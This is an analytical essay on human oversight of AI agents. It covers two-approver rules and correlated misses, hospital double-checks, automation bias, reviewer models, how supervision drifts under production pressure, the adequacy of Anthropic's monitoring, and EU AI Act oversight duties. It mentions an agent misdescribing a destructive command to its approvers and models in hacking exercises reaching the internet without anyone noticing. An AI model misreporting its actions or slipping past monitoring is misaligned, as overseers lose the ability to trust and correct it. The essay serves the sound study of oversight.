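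Amazon says reports of new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools are false. It says only one of the incidents involved AI, and none involved AI-written code. In the incident that involved AI, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

Internal documents suggest that Amazon did tighten its controls on some changes. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites CNBC's report that Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. It also cites the Financial Times, which saw a draft that listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in the incidents and a later version without that line. NDTV, relaying a Business Insider report, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, during which engineers needed two reviews before deploying a change. Amazon's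 denial could still be accurate if engineers needed the two reviews whether or not they had used AI.

If Amazon's account of the cause is right, requiring a senior engineer to approve AI-written code would not have prevented the outage, because no such code was involved. A second engineer might have recognised the bad advice, but one who checked it against the same outdated wiki would probably have agreed with it.

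### What a second approver adds

Suppose each of two approvers misses a share m of dangerous requests. If their misses are unrelated, both miss a share m². Usually they are related, because some requests are harder to spot than others and because both people may rely on the same misleading information. Let r be the correlation between their misses, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they always miss the same requests. The share that both miss is then

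m² + r·m(1 − m).

This follows from the definition of correlation. Each approver's result on a request is either a miss or a catch, so its variance is m(1 − m). The correlation is the amount by which the probability that both approvers miss exceeds m², divided by that variance.

Anthropic's testers missed 86.4% of planted commands. The table shows what a second approver would add at that rate and at two better ones.

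| Each approver misses | One approver catches | Two catch, if misses are unrelated | Two catch, if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86.4% | 13.6% | 25.4% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 62.5% |
| 20% | 80% | 96% | 88% |

With approvers as inattentive as the testers and a correlation of 0.5, the second person stops about six more dangerous commands in every 100, and about 80 still go ahead. The rule works much better when the approvers are already good at catching dangerous commands. Two tired approvers, each catching about 5% as the testers did late in their sessions, would together catch under 10% even if their misses were unrelated. One approver as alert as the testers were early on would catch 17%, so the engineer at 2 a.m. would do better to hand over to a rested colleague than to add a second exhausted one.

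No one seems to have measured r for people who approve agents' actions, so 0.5 is only an illustration. A company could estimate it by planting 100 errors and having two people judge them separately. If each person misses 40 and their misses are unrelated, they should both miss about 16 of the same errors. If they both miss the same 28, r is 0.5, and the company could then look for what those 28 have in common.

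The formula also assumes that each person checks as carefully as they would alone, but they may be less careful because they know someone else will look too. If having a partner cut each tester's detection rate from 13.6% to about 7%, two testers together would catch no more than one working alone, even if their misses were unrelated.

### Double-checking in hospitals

Hospitals provide the best evidence on whether this happens, because many require two nurses to check a medicine before giving it. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), Westbrook, Li, Raban and colleagues watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients in children's wards. The nurses nearly always did the double-checks their hospital required, but rarely did them independently. Most checks were "primed": one nurse gave the other information that could influence the check,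 such as a dose the first nurse had worked out.

Westbrook and colleagues found that, where the hospital required a second check, primed checks did not reduce errors or their severity compared with a single nurse. Double-checks took 6.4 minutes on average, or about 107 hours per 1,000 doses. At that pace, double-checking the engineer's 150 commands would have taken 16 hours.

When nurses double-checked a medicine that didn't require it, errors were less likely and less serious, according to *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Patient Safety Learning's summary of the study. This might be because a nurse who asks for a second opinion has a specific doubt, so her colleague knows to check carefully. But the study was observational, so the nurses who asked may have been more careful, or the doses easier to get right. The finding is at least a reason to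 make it easy for engineers to ask a colleague to check when something looks odd, whether or not the rules require it.

Other research on double-checking is mostly too weak to settle the matter. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* summarises a systematic review, evidently the one by Koyama and colleagues, as finding insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single checking. Most of the comparative studies in the review didn't define independent checking or examine whether nurses did it. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* cites Koyama and colleagues as showing that double-checking is ineffective. That goes too far, because we can't learn much about real checks from studies that mix them with nominal ones.

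In *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer (2018) mention an older, more favourable comparison, in which the error rate was 29% lower when two nurses checked than when one did (2.12 against 2.98 errors per 1,000). They also warn of diffusion of responsibility, in which each checker relies on the other to find the mistake.

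Double-checks seem to work worst under pressure. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, researchers observed staff treating a simulated child in an emergency. They recorded 29 errors that were still fixable when nurses double-checked the medicine, and all 29 reached the patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses checked the incorrect step together and missed the error. A longer checklist would presumably not have helped there, because the check already included the step.

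These results suggest saving double-checks for the riskiest cases. *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, provides only weak evidence against this. Of the 34 units where a second nurse checked only high-risk drugs, 24 reported at least five errors a year, compared with 8 of the 30 that double-checked every drug and 9 of the 24 with no second check. If narrowing the checks caused the errors, units with no second check should have done at least as badly. More likely, the units differed in how readily they reported errors or in how sick their patients were, and the comparison adjusted for neither.

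### Crews and automation

Unlike a nurse checking a colleague's arithmetic, two people who approve an agent's commands are judging a machine's work, and both may defer to it. In *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?* (2000), Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and Rosenblatt compared two-person crews with people working alone in a simulated flight task. Crews were as likely as individuals to miss a problem that the automation failed to flag, and as likely to follow an automated instruction that the other instruments contradicted. Training people about the tendency to defer to automation reduced the second kind of mistake but not the first.

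The parallel with agents is closest when both approvers read the agent's own summary of what it is about to do. If the agent describes a command as "removing temporary tables" but it would remove live ones, two people who read only that description will probably both approve. Adding an approver doesn't help unless they have another source of information, such as a list of tables they pulled from the database themselves.

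### Whether a reviewer model counts as the second person

A reviewer model could supply the second approval at any hour, and it can detect more than a second human would. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers and the reviewer model together would have stopped 89.6% of the planted commands, compared with 13.6% for the testers alone.

Nearly all of that comes from the model. The testers refused only 6 of the commands it let through. They would have refused about 16 if their misses had been unrelated to the model's. Some dangerous commands apparently look harmless to both people and models.

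A person and a model don't satisfy NIST's two-person rule, which requires two individuals, both of whom CM-5(4) holds accountable. The EU's two-person verification duty for some biometric identifications likewise specifies natural persons. In auto mode, the reviewer model checks whether the agent is doing what the engineer asked. Because it starts from her request, it isn't well placed to check whether she should have made it, which is the main reason for bringing in a second person when she is tired and wants to finish.

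Since September 2026, GitHub has let administrators count an approval from Copilot, its AI reviewer, towards the number a pull request requires, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The feature is in public preview and is off by default. Administrators can limit it to particular files, and Copilot's approval lapses if anyone adds new code afterwards, just as a human reviewer's would.

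With the feature on, a project that requires one approval can meet its rule without a second person. GitHub's announcement doesn't specify whether Copilot's approval can count when Copilot's own agent wrote the change. If it can, Copilot could supply the required approval for its own agent's work, though the developer who assigned that work could not. Models from one vendor may well share blind spots, which would mean a high r in the formula. A company whose policy promises review by "a second person" should either leave the feature off, or change the policy and allow the feature only for files where a mistake would do little harm.

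### When to wake a second person

Requiring two approvers makes the most sense when a decision is rare, hard to undo, and one that a second person can judge. Deleting the old tables meets all three conditions. NIST lists dual authorization as an option for similar actions, such as deleting backups and wiping storage media. The same reasoning applies to some changes to oversight settings, because one approval can allow thousands of later actions. Examples are allowing bypass mode on a live system, lifting a company-wide ban on auto mode, and letting Copilot's approvals count. Administrators make these changes so rarely that a second approver adds very little work.

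The second approver also needs to check the action independently before signing. For the deletion, the manager could look up which server holds the old tables, count the records in the new ones and write down what he thinks should be deleted before he sees the agent's command. If his list and the command differ, the deletion waits. The engineer can be the other approver if she has slept, but at 2 a.m. her signature would add almost nothing because she has already admitted that she no longer reads what she approves. NIST suggests rotating approvers to prevent collusion. Rotation may also help with honest mistakes, because two people who always work together could come to trust the same shortcuts.

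Requiring a second signature on each copying command would be a waste. It would turn 150 careless approvals into 300, and each person could assume that the other was reading. One informed person is enough to approve removing the prompts for copying, provided that the database account is restricted and a program compares every batch. That program would catch far more bad copies than a second manager could. A second signature is also wasted on any other approval that people must give many times a day. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of why nurses skip or rush the procedure, lists frequent interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the check is unnecessary. An engineering team on a night shift is likely to have all of these problems.

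Stopping an agent or restoring its prompts should never need two people. NIST advises organisations to weigh the risk of dual authorization where public safety depends on an immediate response. The Air Force allowed a departure from its rule when an emergency immediately threatened people or the security of a weapon, but specified that war exercises didn't count as emergencies. By that standard, a website outage that might last until morning isn't an emergency either.

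If nobody else on call understands the database well enough to question the command that deletes the old tables, the engineer should leave the deletion until someone who does is awake.

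## How organisations loosen supervision under production pressure

Leaving the old tables until morning causes little trouble on one night, but a company that runs a migration every week will notice the delays, and somebody will suggest letting the on-call engineer delete the tables alone. If the company agrees and nothing goes wrong, the next suggestion to loosen supervision is easier to accept. Accident researchers call this gradual loosening "drift" and have two main explanations for it.

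### Two accounts of drift

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, set out the first in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured everyday work as moving within three boundaries. Beyond the first, the organisation goes broke; beyond the second, staff have more work than they will accept; and beyond the third, accidents happen. Managers cut costs to avoid going broke, and staff find easier ways of working to keep their workload acceptable. Both pressures push work towards the accident boundary, which is hard to see until someone crosses it. Safety campaigns push back, but they have to continue for as long as the other pressures do.

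Rasmussen also explained why having several safeguards can hide the problem. If one lapses, nothing visible happens, because the others still hold. In the migration, a database administrator might widen the agent's access because the engineer approves every command, while the engineer stops reading the commands because she believes the access is restricted.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the second account in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard, after the seals in a booster rocket joint failed. Engineers had found damage to these seals on flights since 1981, although the design allowed for none. They analysed the damage, concluded that the joint still had enough margin, and approved further flights. Over time, they came to expect the damage. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.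 She argued that managers had mostly followed NASA's review procedures, and that the standard for acceptable damage had loosened through those reviews. She rejected the popular explanation that managers had knowingly broken the rules to keep to the launch schedule.

The two accounts overlap, since Vaughan also thought production pressure shaped what people at NASA took for granted. But in Rasmussen's account, practice can move away from a written rule that stays the same, whereas in Vaughan's the organisation keeps revising what it accepts, so its people may never feel they are breaking a rule.

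Rasmussen's and Vaughan's accounts lead to different predictions about agents. On Rasmussen's account, approval prompts should disappear first where they take the most time, and supervision should recover somewhat if the company hires more reviewers or relaxes its deadlines. An auditor would find that the logs don't match the policy. On Vaughan's account, supervision should loosen after a run of exceptions that caused no trouble, even if nobody is busier than before. Hiring reviewers wouldn't reverse this, because nobody would see the looser supervision as a problem. The logs would match the current policy, so an auditor would have to compare that policy with older versions and read the reason given for each change to find the loosening.

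### How hindsight can invent drift

Both accounts draw heavily on investigations of past disasters, which makes them easy to apply too widely. Investigators who search a company's records after an accident nearly always find departures from the rules, but they might find just as many at companies that had no accident and so were never investigated.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know how something turned out overestimate how predictable it was, and are largely unaware that knowing the outcome has influenced them. Suppose 200 companies let on-call engineers delete old database tables on their own, and one company loses its data. Investigators will probably describe a gradual decline in safety that led to the loss, even though the other 199 companies made the same decision and saved some time without losing data.

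The original rule may also have been too strict. A company that replaces 150 unread prompts with a program that compares every record has departed from its old standard, but its data is safer. Anyone who calls a change "drift" has to say where the safety boundary was, using evidence that people had before the accident.

An uneventful record is some evidence that the boundary is further away than people feared, so engineers have some reason to rely on it. But the evidence is usually weak. Twenty exceptions with no failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as about 14%, even if somebody would have noticed every failure.

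### From two people in the car to one

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had programmed the software to wait one second before braking after it detected an emergency, because false alarms could cause sudden manoeuvres. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving.

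Uber was therefore relying on the person behind the wheel to step in. She had been looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television programme, until about a second before the impact.

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat behind the wheel, ready to take over, and the other sat in the passenger seat and recorded what the car did. The division then cut the crew to one. The Board attributes this decision to the division rather than to a named manager. After the crash, Uber told the New York Times that the second person's job had been to annotate events, and that it could do this from the car's logs after the car returned to base. The newspaper also reported that some employees had warned managers that a lone operator would find it harder to stay alert on long, monotonous drives.

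Uber used the logs and an improved display for the remaining operator to cover the second person's listed duties. A camera inside the car also recorded the operator, so Uber could have checked afterwards whether its staff were watching the road, but the Board found that it rarely did.

The Board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because her phone had distracted her. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of adequate measures against complacency, all of which the Board traced to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. It concluded that the display had made monitoring simpler, but that removing the second crew member had placed more demands on the remaining operator and taken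 away a layer of protection.

Uber's reasoning was sound for the task it considered, since logs can record what a car did. But a passenger can also notice that the driver is looking at a phone, or shout when someone steps into the road, and anyone who assessed the role from its written job description would miss this. Approval prompts may also have unlisted uses. For instance, they keep the engineer informed of the migration's progress, so a company that removes them should ask what else she will stop noticing.

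The case doesn't fit either account of drift very well, because Uber reduced supervision openly, in a single step and for a stated reason. Halving the crew would also have saved wages, but the Board's conclusions don't depend on that motive. The Board also did not conclude that a second person would certainly have prevented the crash. To judge the decision fairly, we would need to know how often lone operators looked away on the many drives that ended safely, which Uber could have learned from its recordings. After the crash, Uber went back to two people and began monitoring their attention in real time.

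### A company told to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity, measured by the number of pull requests each engineer merged, within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 196,212 pull requests to follow 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

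The company roughly reached its target in the tenth month, when active developers averaged 44.3 pull requests, up from 21.2 in early 2025. By then, AI had written about 90% of them, according to the company's own labels. Total volume had grown 3.1 times while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times, so each reviewer faced about twice as many pull requests.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By the end |
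|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| Given a written comment by a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The share with a written comment nearly halved, to 21%, but the volume was 3.1 times as large, so there were about 1.7 times as many commented reviews as before, spread over 1.5 times as many people. The median reviewer kept writing comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, while silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled. People seem to have done as much careful reviewing as before, and the extra work went to quick approvals or to AI. By the same rough arithmetic, about nine times as many pull requests as before had no human review.

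This differs from approval fatigue, because rested reviewers would have been just as short of time. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so reviewers had more to read in each one.

He and colleagues found no measurable increase in problems with the code when humans reviewed less of it. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These findings count against the simple view that less human checking soon leads to worse results. Perhaps much of the earlier review had caught little, or the AI reviewers caught what people no longer looked for.

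Reviewers may also have sensibly given more attention to AI-written code. After the mandate, AI-written pull requests received about 9% more human comments than comparable ones by the same developers, and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. Reviewers may also have read code that they approved without comment.

This is only limited reassurance, partly because the revert share can fall while the number of reverts rises. For a typical level of AI use in April 2026, the researchers estimated that reverts per developer had grown 1.4 times while all pull requests had grown 1.8 times. Teams can also revert only the faults they notice, and a fault that surfaces two years later doesn't appear in the data. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss undetected defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. None of this evidence covers an agent working on a live database,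 where there may be no pull request to reverse.

Rasmussen's account of drift fits this case better than Vaughan's. Automated review overtook human review within months of the mandate, as the workload grew. Late in the period, however, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval, which made the lighter checking an official process. If managers justified that step by citing the flat revert rate, Vaughan's account would apply too.

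Other companies are putting more weight on this final review. Anthropic describes teams at Adobe and Nuro whose agents work in auto mode and hand finished pull requests to engineers. Jha and colleagues point out that when people approve only the outcome, faults can reach shared systems before anyone checks them. A company that relies more on final review also needs enough reviewers, and the company in this study did not have them.

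### What outsiders can see

The researchers could count reviews at that company because it opened its records. Outsiders usually have to rely on an AI developer's own account of how closely it supervises its agents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing ends that people would object to, partly because Anthropic would probably catch them. An appendix describes programs that search records of internal use after the fact, and safeguards that block actions, such as sandboxes and reviews of pull requests.

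METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them believe its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

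Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. It made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions during Anthropic's review. The veto is less of a concern because the verdict wasn't flattering to Anthropic.

The review covers a single point in time, so it can't show whether Anthropic's monitoring had weakened or had always been at that level. It does suggest that people who read only a company's public account may overestimate its supervision. They would also have trouble noticing if that supervision loosened.

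Mowshowitz, commenting on the same document in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts Anthropic's assurance that it would notice a serious problem. He cites hacking exercises that had unintended internet access, which Anthropic noticed only when it reviewed old runs. He also lists the report's disclosure that agents ran unmonitored and unrestricted with access to sensitive resources. Still, he credits Anthropic for revealing mistakes it could have kept quiet, and says he would have expected some at least as bad.

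In those exercises, Anthropic had removed safeguards to measure its models' hacking skills, rather than dropping human approvals to save time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes running without safeguards as standard for such exercises. This exception had become routine, and its safety depended on isolation that nobody had properly verified.

Vaughan's account only partly fits Anthropic's case. NASA's engineers knew about the damaged seals and explained them away, but Anthropic's staff hadn't noticed the intrusions. Until the company searched its records, the exercises could seem uneventful because nobody had checked them, so their clean record was not evidence of safety.

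After finding an incident that its first search had missed, Anthropic widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. Finding all four is encouraging, but four incidents are a small test of whether the search would catch an unfamiliar kind of failure.

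Like Amazon after its December 2025 outage, Anthropic first blamed a misconfiguration. But the missing safeguard might have caught such an error. Both cases fit Rasmussen's point about layers of protection. Each company could do without one layer as long as another worked, and learned that the other had failed only when something went wrong.

### Warning signs a company can measure

Companies can track a few numbers to look for drift in supervision before an accident. A change in one of them doesn't prove that supervision has become unsafe, because it can also have a harmless cause.

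| Sign | What to record | A harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sessions without prompts | Permission mode, separately for live systems and isolated machines | More work has moved to isolated machines |
| Age of temporary exceptions | Days since approval, number of renewals and the reason for each | The exception was sensible and should go through a full assessment |
| Time spent per approval | Seconds between prompt and answer, by type of action | Prompts have become easier to judge |
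| Reviewers per agent | Requests per reviewer per day, and how long each takes to judge | Agents are sending simpler requests |

A company might compare its share of interactive sessions that start in bypass mode with Anthropic's figure of 25%. That average mixes disposable test machines with live systems, so a company could be well below it and still have a serious problem. Five sessions in bypass mode on the customer database matter more than 500 on disposable machines. Tracking which products staff use won't help much because, as Jha and colleagues note, the same coding agent can need approval for each change in one session and work unattended in another.

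A company that has replaced approval prompts with a reviewer model could also track how often the model blocks an action. At Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a block, which Anthropic takes as evidence that the reviewer has a real effect. A sudden drop would be worth investigating, since it could mean either that the agents have improved or that engineers have moved their riskier sessions to a mode with no reviewer.

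An expiry date keeps a temporary exception from lasting by default, but people can renew the exception, so the reason for renewal is as informative as the exception's age. If an exception is on its fourth renewal and each form gives the reason as "no problems so far", the company is doing roughly what Vaughan described. A renewal is much better supported if it cites a new test or a count of errors that somebody looked for.

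The share of very fast answers to risky requests is a more useful measure of how carefully engineers review than the average time per approval. An engineer who answers in two seconds can't have thought much about an unfamiliar command, but a prompt that stays open for twenty minutes may only mean that she was away from her desk. The measure becomes less useful once reviewers know that managers judge them by it, because they can easily wait ten seconds before pressing yes.

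The number of reviewers per agent can be a misleading measure of their workload if the agents become busier. Suppose five reviewers supervise 40 agents, each agent sends 30 requests a day, and a request takes two minutes to judge properly. That is 40 hours of reviewing a day, or eight hours for each reviewer, which leaves no time for anything else. If the company doubles the number of agents and hires nobody, the reviewers have at most one minute per request. A manager can do this calculation before adding the agents, instead of waiting to see whether approvals speed up.

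The company that doubled its output judged success by the number of merged pull requests, which does not measure how review changed. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for the amount and thoroughness of human review as well as for output. They also recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may go ahead without human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer look at.

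Companies should set warning thresholds before a deadline approaches. For example, they might stop adding agents if more than a tenth of approvals for live systems take under three seconds. The threshold will be partly a guess, but managers can check their decisions against it once they know how things turned out. Somebody who isn't judged on output should watch the figures.

Measurement also has to begin early. The software company's records start 17 months before the mandate, so the researchers could see how much its reviewing had changed. A company that starts counting only after loosening supervision has no earlier level to compare with, so its current practice may look normal.

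## Where law or a regulator limits the decision

The engineer's company is almost entirely free to choose how to supervise her migration. European data-protection law requires a company to keep customer records secure, but it doesn't specify who must approve an agent's commands. The law limits this choice more for some other kinds of work.

Suppose the same company uses an agent to rank 400 job applicants and email the ones it turns down. A recruiter approves each rejection before the agent sends it. After approving 150, she wants the agent to send the rest without her approval. If the company operates in the EU, her manager's consent may not be enough to allow this, at least from December 2027.

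### Which agents the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its most demanding requirements on "high-risk" systems. Examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include software that sorts CVs or scores exams, and safety components in critical infrastructure. An agent that moves customer records between tables would not normally fall under any of these.

The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission argues that the existing definitions are broad enough to cover them, though it calls its views preliminary. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) see significant obstacles because the EU wrote the Act before agents were in wide use.

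The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify a system by what it is for, regardless of human involvement. A company therefore can't avoid the high-risk class by having a person approve the agent's actions. The recruiter's agent is high-risk whether she approves every rejection or none. Splitting the job among several agents wouldn't avoid the class either, since the Commission would judge them as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose.

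The draft allows exemptions for narrow or preparatory tasks, but never for systems that profile people. A provider may cite the amount of human involvement as evidence that a task is only preparatory. A company relying on such an exemption should be careful about reducing supervision later, because letting the agent decide could remove the grounds for the exemption.

General-purpose agents are harder to classify. Under the draft, if a vendor presents a product as suitable for nearly everything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes them. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank report, describes HR staff who use a general assistant to summarise CVs and sometimes to compare candidates. According to the report, it is unclear whether their employer then takes on the duties of a provider of a high-risk system. An agent connected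 to a company's records could also end up doing such work without anyone assigning it. The question is unsettled, although CERRE's members include Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from a narrow reading of the Act.

### What a supervisor must be able to do

The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out what a high-risk system must make possible. The provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

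- understand the system's limits and monitor how it works
- stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- interrupt the system so that it halts "in a safe state".

The oversight has to suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, but a person doesn't have to approve every action. For example, it might be enough for a recruiter to check a sample of rankings and be able to reverse a rejection before the email goes out. The overseers have to be natural persons, so a company could use a reviewer model as one of its safeguards but not as the overseer.

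The item about over-reliance may have the least effect, because the survey by Wu and colleagues gave little evidence that people check more carefully when they know about a risk.

The requirement for a safe state could demand much more than a stop button. Stopping the migration at 2 a.m., for example, would leave it half done. A provider of a high-risk agent would also have to work out at which points the agent can safely stop.

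According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers, the companies that use these systems, must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A recruiter who spots a bad rejection but needs a manager's permission to stop the agent arguably lacks the authority. If the company gives her 300 requests an hour, she arguably lacks the support, though the article sets no maximum. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams point to an organisational chart and assume it satisfies the oversight duty.

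Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their staff and resources, but only to carry out the oversight measures the provider has indicated. The company can decide which recruiter checks the rejections and when she works, but it can't drop the check if the provider's instructions require one. So the Act gives the provider much of the authority over reductions in oversight. How much this protects anyone depends on the instructions, which a provider could write loosely.

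### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 sets a minimum number of people only for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by features such as their faces. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. According to one of the Act's explanatory recitals, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the two may work for different organisations, and one may be the person operating the system.

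The word "separately" matters because double-checks in hospitals did little when one nurse had already told the other what to expect. An operator in a hurry can't waive the rule, because only legislators can make an exception. That exception is wide, though. EU or national legislators can lift the requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider two checks disproportionate, and a wrong match in those fields can do a person serious harm.

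### Whether dropping a check creates a new system

The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a "substantial modification" as a change to a system already on the market or in service. The change must be unforeseen and unplanned in the provider's initial conformity assessment, the process of showing that the system meets the high-risk requirements. It must also affect compliance with those requirements or alter the system's intended purpose.

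Human oversight is one of the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, so removing it can count as a substantial modification. CERRE lists changed oversight arrangements, replaced guardrails and altered safety thresholds among the changes that may affect compliance. A substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment, and a company that substantially modifies someone else's system takes on the provider's duties.

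The recruiter's change is probably not substantial if the provider assessed the agent both with and without approval of each rejection, because the provider then foresaw her switch. If the provider assessed it only with a person approving each rejection, and her company built a way around the approval prompt, the change probably is substantial and the company has also ignored the instructions.

The difficult case is a setting that the provider supplied but never properly assessed. CERRE describes a similar case in which an HR department uses the vendor's configuration screen to lower the cut-off for shortlisting candidates. This may change the risk even though the code and training data stay the same. CERRE does not settle the case and asks the Commission for guidance.

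Providers therefore have a reason to describe many permission modes in the first assessment, so that customers can switch between them freely. This would be useful if providers tested each mode, but much less useful if they only listed them.

Supervision can also weaken when a different system changes. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to rate patients' risk before surgery and another to monitor them afterwards. The second applies looser alarm thresholds to low-risk patients to reduce alarm fatigue among staff. If the first system's provider recalibrates it, the second may work less well, even though nobody has changed the second system and the update to the first probably isn't a substantial modification. An automatic rule that relaxes approval prompts according to another model's risk score could fail in the same way.

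### When the rules start, and what they leave open

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by safety law. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, systems on the market before a cut-off date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly. The draft guidelines also give a separate deadline of August 2030 for such systems if they are intended for public authorities.

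The Commission's guidance is also unfinished. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists the guidelines the Commission planned to develop in 2026, including some on substantial modification and on deployers' duties. The draft guidelines on classification were open for comment until 23 June, and the law firm Slaughter and May noted that there was no formal timeline for adopting them. Even the final version won't be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

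The articles on oversight and modification don't specify who inside a company may loosen supervision during a running task, how long a reduction may last, or who must restore the check afterwards. It is also unclear whether a one-hour reduction counts as a "change to an AI system". The phrase suggests something more lasting, but an agent could reject 250 applicants in that hour.

A regulator might find Article 26 easier to use in such a case, because it could ask whether the company followed the provider's instructions during that hour without showing that the company had created a new system. Deployers must keep any of the system's automatic logs under their control for at least six months, so the regulator may have evidence to check.

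### Who may release a blocked trade

The EU's rules for algorithmic trading specify much more exactly who may override a control. Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires investment firms to check orders against limits on price, value and volume before sending them to a trading venue. Sometimes a firm wants to send an order that its controls have blocked, for instance because the order is unusually large but genuine.

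Article 15 of the regulation permits this override only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The firm's risk-management function must verify it, and a designated individual at the firm must authorise it. As with the emergency rule for nuclear plants, the firm must settle in advance who can decide.

A trader can't use one blocked order as a reason to have the controls switched off for the night. In Claude Code, by contrast, the prompt for a single command may include an option to switch to auto mode.

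Under the same article, a trading system must shut off after a set number of repeated automated executions of a strategy, and stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Claude Code's fallback after repeated blocks is similar, except that any user at the prompt can return the session to auto mode.

The trading rule would suit the deletion of the old tables. The database manager could verify that one command, and somebody the company had named beforehand could authorise it. The rule would be too strict for the copying, because the engineer wants to drop the prompts for a whole class of actions. A price or an order size is also easy to check against a numerical limit, while the danger of a database command often depends on what the tables contain.

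### Taking the driver out of the car

California requires a company that has permission to test self-driving cars with a safety driver to get a separate permit before running them without one. By contrast, Uber itself decided to cut its test crews in Arizona from two people to one.

The state can also restrict driverless cars that are already in service. On 11 November 2026 it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) reports that several of the cars had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that no collisions or injuries had resulted. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept its cars running on city streets.

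Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Even with that average, Waymo may have a serious weakness in rare situations such as a closed freeway. The ban applied only to the kind of road where the problem had appeared. A company supervising agents could likewise respond to a bad deletion by restoring the prompts for deletions but not for copying.

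A regulator would find this much harder with coding agents. Driverless cars operate in public under a permit, and highway patrol officers notice when one drives badly. Nobody needs a permit to run an agent on a private database, and if the agent fails, the company may be the only one to find out, or may not notice either.

### Guidance and voluntary commitments

Official advice written specifically for agents is mostly voluntary. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It recommends, but does not legally require, that organisations define significant checkpoints at which a person has to approve the agent's actions.

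The model risk guidance that US federal bank regulators issued in April 2026 excludes generative and agentic AI, according to Hsu and colleagues. They worry that if an agent causes serious harm at a bank before there is a shared way to describe such systems, regulators will respond with crude rules.

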